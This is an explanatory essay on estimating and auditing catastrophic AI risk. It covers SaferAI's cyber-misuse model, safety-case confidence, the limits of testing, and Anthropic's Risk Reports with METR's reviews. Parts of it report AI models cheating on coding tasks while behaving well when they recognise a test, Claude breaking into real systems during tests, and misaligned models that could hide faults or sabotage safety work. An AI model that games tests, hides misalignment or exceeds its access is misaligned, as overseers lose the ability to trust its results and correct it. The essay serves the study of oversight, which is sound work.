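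The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and picked five from each benchmark. They then asked experts to imagine a model that could solve everything up to a certain task but little beyond it. The experts estimated how likely an attacker with full use of that model would be to succeed at a given stage. The answers for the five tasks link benchmark scores to probabilities, so a developer can test a new model and look up the corresponding estimate.

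SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each question, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. One scenario needed 50 such answers from each expert. The experts answered alone, discussed their reasons in a workshop led by superforecasters, and answered again. This took eight weeks and cost $10,000 for one scenario, in which criminals lock a small company's files and demand a ransom, according to SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity experts, and a human expert looked for implausible answers.

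The weakest part of the method is the step from benchmark results to estimates of crime. Some experts thought the task they were shown had little to do with the stage they had to estimate. Neither benchmark tests how well a model can deceive people, although many attacks begin with a deceptive email.

### An example with ranges

The following figures are invented. They describe a three-stage ransom attack, and the three right-hand columns assume that the attackers use a particular AI model.

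| Input | Without AI | Lowest | Best guess | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| Getting into the network | 10% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Taking control of important machines | 50% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Locking the files | 40% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $250,000 | $500,000 | $1 million |
| Damage per year | $10 million | $5 million | $45 million | $432 million |

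No input varies by more than a factor of four, but the highest total is 86 times the lowest.

SaferAI combines its inputs in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each point represents an uncertain event or quantity and arrows lead to it from whatever it directly depends on. Each point has a set of probabilities for every combination of values those things can take. Here, arrows lead from the benchmark scores to the stages of the attack. Suppose testers think there is a 30% chance that a new model can solve a certain hard task, and that attackers would get into a computer network 30% of the time with a model that can solve it and 10% of the time with one that can't. The overall probability of getting in is then 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 10% = 16%. If a test shows that the model can solve the task, the probability rises to 30%, and the estimate of total damage rises with it.

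The inputs in the table are unlikely to all be at the same end of their ranges. To allow for this, a method called Monte Carlo sampling picks a random value for each input, giving more weight to plausible values, multiplies them, and repeats this thousands of times. Suppose each range in the table has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and the inputs vary independently, each following a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The median total is then about $46 million a year, and 90% of the totals fall between $16 million and $138 million. The top of that range is about nine times the bottom, a ratio more than twice that of the most uncertain input.

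If the errors aren't independent, the range can be much wider. An AI model that is better than expected at one stage will probably be better than expected at the others too, so the range widens towards the 86-fold one. SaferAI allows for part of this by taking all the inputs for each repetition from the same expert, so it doesn't combine one expert's high guess for a stage with another's low guess for the next.

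A regulator with a limit of $100 million a year would still have to decide whether this model passes. The median estimate of the damage is well below the limit, but there is about a 12% chance that the damage exceeds it. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that one can use the upper end of an estimate to be cautious, or the lower end to avoid unnecessary rules. Anyone who sets a limit should therefore specify which part of the range has to fall below it.

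### Results for the nine cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* reports that estimated damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios with AI as capable as the best of late 2025. The proportional increase was largest for the amateur fraudster. The estimates were even higher for a hypothetical model that could solve every task in both benchmarks.

Estimated damage fell in the scenarios for government espionage and for ransom attacks on large companies. This probably reflects the way Claude made its estimates more than any real effect on crime. Claude thought current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is possible. But it also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the original estimates. If a range includes a small chance of enormous damage, cutting that part off lowers the average even when the best guess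 stays the same.

SaferAI compared Claude's estimates with those of human experts on the one scenario both had estimated. Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities such as the number of attackers, Claude's figures were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so the two estimates of the total increase in damage could differ by more than a factor of ten. The other eight scenarios use only Claude's figures, so SaferAI suspects that their estimates are too low, though nobody knows whether the humans were closer to the truth.

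The nine human experts' estimates also had problems. People who disagree with most of their colleagues should usually be less certain, so SaferAI checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when their best guess was further from the group's average. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert and only 0.08 for another. One expert's figure for AI-assisted attackers was a third of the figure without AI, apparently because they had ignored the starting estimate.

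The human experts' distribution of total damage was so lopsided that its average lay above the middle half of the results. With the kind of curve in the example, that can happen only if the 90% range spans a factor of about 85 or more. The range was also wider for more capable imagined AI, which makes sense because the experts had seen what current models could do but had to guess about stronger ones. Claude's uncertainty showed no such pattern. Across the nine scenarios, no single input accounted for most of the uncertainty, so better data on any one input wouldn't reduce it much.

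SaferAI advises against using the exact figures for decisions. The figures describe the AI of late 2025, well before OpenAI judged that Astra had reached its Critical level for cyberattacks. SaferAI also assumed that defenders don't improve and that every attacker has unrestricted use of the AI. A developer assessing its own product would have to account for the probability that attackers get past its safeguards. In the example, the AI adds $35 million a year to the damage, but it would add about $3.5 million if safeguards kept out nine attackers in ten.

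### Asking for the total directly

A commenter on SaferAI's post suspected that experts would estimate risk better if someone described a new model to them and asked how much damage it would cause in a year. They could then account for the fact that a profitable attack attracts many more criminals, and that victims who lose enough money improve their defences. SaferAI's formula treats the number of attacks and the damage from each as unrelated. The commenter also thought that experts who agree about every stage but disagree about the total must disagree about the formula, and that SaferAI hides this disagreement by choosing the formula for them.

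SaferAI's researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people asked a broad question may each imagine a different attack. Dividing the attack into stages also shows defenders where attackers fail most often. The researchers conceded that errors in combining the stages might cancel out the benefit of better answers about each stage. They would like to use direct estimates to check the detailed ones. That seems the best course, because a large gap between the two would at least show that something was wrong.

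Some studies have already asked people to estimate the total probability of harm. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* asked a small group about worms, which are programs that spread by themselves from computer to computer. The group's median probability of a worm doing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled when they assumed that AI able to make worms was widely available. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median specialist put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

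The second result is in a form that can be compared with a risk limit. The British limit for accidents at a single site, if scaled proportionally, would allow a disaster this large about once in 10 million years. An increase of 1.2 percentage points a year is 120,000 times that rate. But the increase covers everyone who might use such models, not just one company's customers.

### Putting a number in a safety case

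A developer could also include a probability in a safety case. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried this with Assurance 2.0, a method for building such arguments and looking for their faults. The top claim in their example is "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". It depends on the claims that the model wouldn't help attackers carry out known kinds of cyberattack, even without safeguards, and that it creates no risk of new kinds. Each of these depends on further claims and eventually on evidence such as test results.

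Reviewers check that the conclusion follows from the claims and that the evidence is strong enough. They also look for "defeaters", reasons a claim might be wrong. For example, a model may have failed a test only because the testers gave it poor instructions. Barrett and colleagues want outsiders to join this search because developers tend to overlook faults in their own systems. The reviewers then estimate the probability that each part of the argument is true. To make this step easier to repeat, Barrett and colleagues had language models play the experts, much as SaferAI did.

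Combining these probabilities is difficult. Barrett and colleagues took a small piece of the argument with seven parts, all of which had to be true. To be 95% confident in the whole piece, they needed to be about 99.3% confident in each part, since 0.993^7 ≈ 0.95. Adding the seven doubts of 0.7% gives almost the same answer, a total doubt of 4.9%. With 98% confidence in each part, multiplying gives only 87%, and few people can reliably tell whether they are 98% or 99.3% sure of something. A complete safety case has many more parts, and if it had 70, each at 99.3%, the product would be 61%.

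Multiplying assumes that the doubts are unrelated, but adding them doesn't. Barrett and colleagues suggest that confidence might be higher if several different arguments supported the same claim. If two independent arguments each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is only 1%. But the arguments may share a weakness, such as relying on tests in which the model didn't show its full ability.

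Confidence of 95% in a safety case would mean that the reviewers see a 5% chance that the argument fails to establish its claim, not that the chance of a cyberattack is 5%. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a weather forecaster who predicts sunshine and is right 19 times out of 20, where the 95% describes the forecaster's reliability rather than the weather. The top claim of a safety case can also include a probability, as a forecast can. For example, a developer might claim that the chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack is at most 1% a year. It could probably be more confident in this than in a claim that its model poses no risk at all.

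Suppose a safety case claims that the risk of a catastrophe is 1 in a million a year, and reviewers are 95% confident in the argument. If the argument is wrong, they think the risk would be 1 in 1,000. Their overall estimate is

0.95 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.05 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1/20,000,

about 50 times the figure in the claim, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. Their confidence would have to be about 99.9% before the two parts were equal. The physicists who asked whether an atomic bomb could ignite the air had the same problem. A developer therefore can't support a claim of 1 in a million just by calculating that figure.

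### Unsolved problems

In 2026, 22 experts met to discuss what would make AI risk models reliable. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) reports that they left most of the important questions open, beginning with how to handle inputs that depend on each other. A model with five inputs has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten inputs has 45. Most researchers assume that the inputs are independent. Estimating the relationships would mean asking experts for many more guesses, which might add more error than it removed.

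Another open question is how many scenarios are enough. Any set of scenarios leaves some out, so the workshop's participants thought that many current methods may give only a lower bound on the total risk. A company can use a lower bound to help choose between precautions, but not to show that its total risk is below a limit.

The participants were also sceptical that more detail would help. Using more stages can make an estimate look more accurate while adding guesses that have little evidence behind them. The participants preferred to build several models of the same danger and compare the results. If two models give different estimates of the damage but the same ranking of precautions, a company still knows which precaution to adopt first. But a shared ranking isn't enough to show whether the risk is within a limit, because one model's estimate might be above the limit and the other's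 below it.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using much larger Bayesian networks to set thresholds. Researchers could include defences as well as attacks, and update the probabilities as evidence arrives. But the number of probabilities they need can grow very fast. An event that depends on ten yes-or-no conditions needs 1,024, one for each combination of conditions. An ordinary Bayesian network also can't contain loops, so it is poorly suited to a contest in which attackers and defenders respond to each other.

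Language models could supply all those probabilities cheaply. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues that they could produce thousands of estimates and repeat them whenever the threat changes. The workshop's participants were interested but worried that the estimates would come from the same kind of system whose danger they were supposed to measure. This concern matters less for estimating the cost of a ransom attack than for estimating whether AI models would deceive people, because a deceptive model would have a reason to give a low answer. It is also unclear whether anyone can check such estimates against events.

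The 2025 proposal *Dark Speculation* tries to deal with missing scenarios. One group of people writes detailed accounts of possible catastrophes, including what might stop them. A second group estimates the probability and cost of each, as an insurer does for a disaster it has never had to pay for. Decision-makers then combine the estimates. Keeping the groups separate is sensible, because people who have spent weeks on a vivid story may start to believe it. But insurers can usually correct their prices as claims come in, and nobody could correct these estimates that way. Listing more scenarios can also push the total too high, as listing more causes can in a survey.

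### Why loss of control is harder to model

Criminals and spies existed before AI, so researchers studying misuse can start from how many there are, what they want and how often they fail. There have been few biological attacks, but even the absence of attacks provides some information. Fifty years without a certain kind of attack would make a rate above about 6% a year unlikely, although that is too short a record to distinguish 0.3% from 0.03%.

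Almost every term in SaferAI's formula is hard to apply to loss of control. The attacker would be the AI model, and the number of attempts would depend on its inclinations, which are hard to test and which all copies of the model would share. The stages are also uncertain. For cyberattacks, SaferAI took them from a public catalogue of methods used by real attackers, but Jackson and colleagues note that no such catalogue exists for loss of control. A very capable system might also use a route that nobody had listed, or change its route when people blocked the first one.

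SaferAI plans to extend its work to biological and similar weapons, and then to loss of control. One of its researchers wrote in a comment on its post that they were taking a very different and more qualitative approach to loss of control.

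## Can anyone check a claim that the risk is below a limit?

The most direct way to check a claimed failure rate is to run the system many times and count the failures. But if a developer claims that its model does something dangerous at most once in a million tasks, an auditor would need to give the model a very large number of tasks to check the claim this way.

### How much testing can show

If each task has an independent probability *p* of failure, the chance of no failures in *n* tasks is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After a clean record, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below the value of *p* that would have produced such a record only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives

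*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a thousand tasks produce no failures, the auditor can therefore conclude only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%. To support a claim that the rate is below one in a million, the auditor needs about three million tasks without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one task fails.

Showing that software meets aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour would take three billion hours without a failure, which is about 342 years for a fleet of 1,000 test aircraft flying day and night. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, concluded that nobody could show by testing that software was this reliable. They also considered ways to reduce the testing needed, such as having separate teams write two versions of a program, so that the aircraft is in danger only if both fail. If each version failed once in 30,000 hours, independently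 of the other, both would fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Proving that two versions fail independently would again take an impossible amount of testing.

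Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, of City University in London, reached a similar conclusion the same year using Bayes' rule. If you start with no particular opinion about a program's failure rate and then see it run for *t* hours without failing, you should give it only a 50% chance of running for another *t* hours. You can be much more confident only if you had strong reasons to trust the program before you tested it. Your confidence then comes mostly from those reasons, and the tests won't convince somebody who doesn't share them.

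The Federal Aviation Administration conceded in its 1988 guide to its one-in-a-billion rule that nobody can feasibly assess how many errors remain in finished software. Aviation regulators therefore check how carefully the manufacturer developed the software instead of asking for a failure probability, and they demand more care when a failure would do more harm. Under the industry's current standard, DO-178C, the most critical software must meet 71 objectives. For example, engineers must be able to trace every piece of code to a requirement, and people other than the programmers must check much of the work.

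Aviation doesn't apply its numerical risk limit to its own software. Its substitute, which involves tracing code to requirements, is hard to apply to AI. Developers train a language model instead of writing its behaviour line by line, so an inspector has no such code to trace.

### Models that recognise tests

The formula 3/*n* also assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. Unlike a valve, an AI model may recognise a test and perform better because of it. Researchers call the ability to recognise tests evaluation awareness. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) raised it as a possible weakness in the evidence about Claude Opus 4.6.

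*Anthropic Risk Report*, Thezvi's commentary on a document that Anthropic published in August 2026, describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained an early version of the model Opus 4.8 to pursue high scores by any means. When researchers gave it coding tasks that it couldn't solve honestly, it often cheated. It cheated significantly less when they presented the tasks as a test for cheating, and it often reasoned that the testers wanted it not to cheat. Before this training, telling the model that the tasks were a test for cheating made little difference. The result shows that a model can pass a test for a fault that it has, but not that ordinary models behave like this one, because Anthropic made it this way on purpose.

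More testing doesn't solve this. Suppose testers think there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerous but always recognises tests and behaves well during them. Such a model would pass three million tests as easily as ten, so a clean record can't lower that 5% estimate. It should even raise the estimate slightly, because it rules out some of the models that would fail openly.

Real models don't recognise every test, and testers can make their tests look more like ordinary use. Anthropic argues that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its assessments. Thezvi replies that it undermines them much more if the model is dangerously misaligned, which is the case the assessments are meant to detect. That seems right, and it means that a good test result is weakest as evidence against dangerous misalignment.

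### When the argument itself may be wrong

Since testing can't establish very low risks, people support them with arguments. The chance that the argument is wrong can matter far more than the risk it calculates, as with the safety case that claimed a risk of 1 in a million. In 2010 Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg put this in a general form. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

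P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*).

A safety argument provides only P(*X* given *A*). Say it gives a risk of one in a billion, and that arguments of this quality are wrong one time in a thousand. The overall risk then depends almost entirely on how dangerous the activity would be if the argument failed:

| Risk if the argument is wrong | Overall risk |
|---|---|
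| 1 in a million | About 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10,000 |

In the second row, the real figure is a thousand times the claimed one. Lowering the claimed figure from one in a billion to one in a trillion would hardly change the real one.

A one-in-a-thousand chance that an expert argument is wrong is not an especially harsh estimate. Ord and his colleagues noted that scientists retract some published papers, and that many flawed papers are never retracted. They distinguished errors in the underlying theory, in the model of the particular situation and in the calculation. American weapons designers made a modelling error in 1954, when they treated one form of lithium in a hydrogen bomb as inert. The lithium reacted, and the bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force, spreading fallout over inhabited islands and a Japanese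 fishing boat. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because of a simpler error, a mix-up between metric and American units.

The obvious objection is that the figure in the left-hand column is itself a guess. If a proof that a new toaster can't destroy the world contains a mistake, the toaster is still harmless, because there was never any reason to fear it. Physicists could say something similar about the collider at Brookhaven. This reply is much weaker for advanced AI, because many researchers put the risk at several per cent before hearing any particular safety argument. Anyone who agrees with them should put a large number in that column.

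The formula also shows how reliable a safety argument has to be. If you think AI would have a 1% annual chance of causing extinction if the argument were wrong, and the limit is 1 in 100 million a year, the argument's chance of being wrong must be below one in a million. Any argument about a technology this new is unlikely to be that reliable.

### The reactor study and the space shuttle

Official estimates have failed in both of the ways described so far. In 1975 a team led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, completed the Reactor Safety Study, the first full probabilistic risk assessment of American nuclear plants. It put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. Its public summary estimated that an accident at any of 100 reactors was about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteorite was.

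After complaints about the study, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. In 1978 the group reported that it couldn't tell whether the meltdown estimate was too high or too low, but was certain that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty. It found that data were often poor, and that the analysts had struggled to account for single causes that disable several systems at once and for what operators might do in an accident. The group also thought the study's summary made the risks look better established than they were. In January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island, the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it did not consider the overall risk estimate reliable.

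Three Mile Island didn't prove the estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year wrong. American power reactors have now run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years, and at that rate the chance of at least one meltdown would be about 22%. Half a century of operation is still too little to distinguish that rate from one several times higher.

The space shuttle is a clearer example. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the loss of *Challenger* in January 1986, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle. Working engineers said about 1 in 100 and managers said about 1 in 100,000. Feynman remarked that, on the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. He also compared these estimates with the record of earlier solid-fuel rockets, which had failed on 121 of nearly 2,900 flights, or about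 1 in 25. He thought special care might bring this down to 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

*Challenger* was lost on the programme's 25th flight. The 24 successful flights before it gave almost no help in deciding between the two estimates, because that many successes in a row had a 79% chance of happening even if the engineers were right. With the accident included, the record was nearly 800 times more likely under the engineers' estimate than under the managers'. By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

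The managers already had a warning, so better data wouldn't have been enough. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets on several flights before a failed seal destroyed *Challenger*. In one case it eroded a third of a seal's radius, and managers described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman later objected that the seals weren't designed to erode at all, so the erosion was a sign that nobody understood what was happening.

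This sort of analysis can still help people decide which failures to worry about. The Lewis group criticised the reactor study's numbers but praised its method, and wanted regulators to use that method more. Regulators had concentrated on a sudden break in a very large pipe, but the study found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk. Both played a part in the accident at Three Mile Island, where coolant escaped through a valve that had stuck open and operators, who misread the situation, cut back the emergency cooling.

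Rankings like this can be right even when the totals are wrong. If every estimate is ten times too low, the most dangerous fault is still at the top of the list, but a plant with nine times the permitted risk would appear to be below the limit.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic now regularly publishes assessments of the catastrophic risk from its models, as its policy requires. The August *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long and covers models that existed on 15 July, including the unreleased Model 2. Its longest argument is about misaligned models misusing their access inside a powerful organisation. The report lists eight ways this could lead to disaster, such as a model undermining safety research, corrupting the data used to train its successors, or distorting a government's decisions.

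For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic breaks the risk down as

probability that it occurs × harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents.

The argument then consists of eight claims, nearly all of which include a verbal rating.

| What the claim is about | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|
| 1. Models have strong covert capabilities, meaning that they could undermine oversight without anyone noticing | Unlikely |
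| 2. Expected harm from misalignment that people know about | Low |
| 3. Unknown, severe misalignment that would appear across many situations | Very unlikely |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment that appears only in particular situations | Low |
| 5. People would prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment in claims 2 and 4 | Likely |
| 6. People would prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment in claim 3 | Somewhat likely |
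| 7. The eight routes to disaster are a sufficient list | No rating |
| 8. Risk from misalignment that somebody engineered deliberately | Low |

This is much easier to criticise than a bare number. Thezvi, for example, disagrees with claim 6 because people are unlikely to be already containing severe misalignment that they haven't noticed. He also rejects claim 7, because a company that has prepared for eight dangers it thought of has shown little about how it would cope with a ninth it had not thought of.

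The claims also depend on one another. According to thezvi, Anthropic acknowledges that if claim 1 is false, many of the others fail too. Most of the evidence against hidden misalignment is that nobody has found any, which is reassuring only if the models couldn't have hidden it. The conclusion therefore can't be much more certain than claim 1, and Anthropic says only that claim 1 is "unlikely" to be false.

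### What does "low" mean?

Thezvi knows of no strict definition of "very low", "low" and "medium", and he calls the final rating "kind of vibey". Without a definition, nobody can compare the rating with a numerical limit. People can agree on a phrase and still mean different odds by it. In 1951, American intelligence analysts agreed to write that there was a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia. When one of them, Sherman Kent, asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

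Verbal ratings are also hard to combine. Anthropic gives four lines of evidence for its "very unlikely" rating in claim 3. Taken separately, two make this kind of misalignment "unlikely" and two make it "somewhat unlikely". If you start from even odds and read these as 15% and 30%, the four would combine to about 0.6% if they were independent. If they all rested on the same facts, you would have no reason to go below 15%. "Very unlikely" could describe 0.6% but hardly 15%, and readers can't calculate which is closer without numbers or a statement of how far the evidence overlaps.

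The overall rating for misalignment rose from "very low" in February to "low" in August. Axios reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. In a passage thezvi quotes, the company said its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", but it chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. It was sensible to let doubt about the argument raise the estimate, as Ord and his colleagues would advise. But thezvi points out that "very low" was never an option, because Claim 8 rates one part of the risk as "low" and a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. He is inclined to call the risk "medium".

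A second rating, for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, rose for a different reason. Anthropic uses automatic filters to stop its models from giving such help. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these filters did not work from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors converse with the models to help train them. About 50,000 people had access. Anthropic then retroactively changed its February rating for this threat from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) counts four threats in total, two of which moved up, with none rated above "low".

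Anthropic reviewed the conversations and found no clear malicious use, according to iXBT's *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026). There may well have been no harm. But when Anthropic published its February rating, the bioweapons filters had been off for nine months, and the report hadn't considered the platforms where they were off. The report's reasoning might have been sound if the filters had been on.

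Ord and his colleagues had this kind of failure in mind, and this case gives a rough idea of how often such failures happen. If each of four ratings had a 1 in 1,000 chance of resting on a serious mistake, the chance of finding even one would be only 0.4%. Anthropic found one within six months, and as a result now considers other undiscovered problems more likely.

### METR's reviews

Outsiders learned about the filters because Anthropic told them. They have had more chance to check other parts of the reports, mainly through the non-profit METR. Anthropic's first attempt at such an assessment, in October 2025, came with a METR review, and METR has reviewed several since. It hasn't always agreed with Anthropic, and didn't think the February report adequately supported its conclusion about the danger from automated AI research.

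METR then reviewed two sections of the August report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from the report alone, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. According to Thezvi's summary, they questioned the method but affirmed that the risk is low. If the method doesn't establish that conclusion, the reviewers must have had other reasons to accept it, and a reader checking the rating needs to look at those reasons.

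For the section on automated research, METR had far more access, including a private version of the report and a large amount of internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. Anthropic also thought those models had not crossed its early-warning threshold, but METR finds it plausible that they already had.

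The threshold is numerical, a doubling of the pace of progress because of AI, but two well-informed organisations still came to different views about it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR thought AI was responsible for much of the increase. Whether that crosses the threshold depends on AI's share of the increase. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 70% of the increase, AI alone has multiplied the pace by 1.7, which is below the threshold. Nobody can observe how fast the company would have moved without AI, so that share has to be estimated.

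Readers can't easily judge who is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the danger. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean the public still can't check the findings for itself. It has to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement.

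### What an audit could cover

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of auditing is premature. Companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way of measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. An auditor asked whether the risk is "low" can only offer another opinion, though much of what goes into such an opinion can be checked.

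An audit could start with the data, and preparing that data for outside reviewers can reveal gaps before the reviewers find anything themselves. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of tests for cases where Claude might have reached the internet, and disclosed three in which Claude had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of records. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, an outside reviewer, and they contained a fourth break-in. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million records and found no others as serious.

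Auditors can also repeat the tests. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic itself warned that many safety tests are easy to manipulate and hard to reproduce, and that results can change when a question becomes multiple-choice. If a developer records exactly how it ran a test, an auditor can vary those details and see whether the conclusion holds.

The assumptions behind an estimate may be more important than the data, and some are easy to check. An auditor could have found the gap in February by listing every group with access to Anthropic's models and asking for proof that the filters worked for each. Other assumptions are about what people will do with a model. Ziosi and colleagues found that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, so an auditor could ask for such a list and look for what is missing.

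A second team could also estimate the risk independently. Around 2000, seven European teams analysed the same ammonia storage plant, and their estimates of how often particular accidents would happen differed by orders of magnitude. If a company had hired only one of those teams, nobody would have known how much the estimates could vary. Ideally, the second team should write down its estimate before it sees the company's, because people tend to stay close to a number they have already heard. It should also express the risk as a number. Anthropic and METR both call the risk from the July models low, but if one means 1 in 100 and the other 1 in 100,000, they disagree by a factor of 1,000, as NASA's managers and engineers did.

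Forecasts of smaller harms are easier to check against events. A developer could state in advance how many times in the coming year its models will break into a system without permission, or how often a safeguard will be found switched off. If it forecasts an average of one break-in and four happen, it should explain the difference, since four or more would have had a probability of about 2%. That figure assumes the break-ins are independent. All four break-ins by Anthropic's models happened in tests built by the same outside partner, after a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet, so they are closer to one failure than to four. Bad forecasts of such events would be a strong reason to doubt that a company can estimate the chance of extinction, though good ones wouldn't show that it can.

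All of this checking takes people. In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR's researchers the same access as employees. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes several security professionals who welcomed this, and one, Jacob Krell, who objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He noted that large banks have teams of resident examiners. Six people can still find serious problems in the places they look, but if they report none in the rest of the company, that is little evidence that none exist there.

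The incentive to report a low number may be the hardest thing to audit. A company that has to meet a limit benefits from every favourable assumption, and each one may look reasonable. Economists studied a similar problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit, regardless of actual emissions. In a two-year experiment with 473 factories, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid them from a central fund and checked their readings with a second measurement. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

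METR already meets one of those conditions, because it is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it reviews. However, those companies give it free use of their models and decide what it may see. Nobody assigns it to review a company that doesn't want it to. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, but thezvi notes that it hadn't done so for the August report.

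Penalties for the wrong thing can make the problem worse. Anthropic reported its broken filters and raised its own rating, and most of the headlines that followed were bad. If a regulator also fined companies for revising an estimate upwards, companies would learn to look less hard for mistakes. It would make more sense to punish a company for hiding a problem that an auditor then finds, and to be more lenient when the company finds and reports the problem itself.
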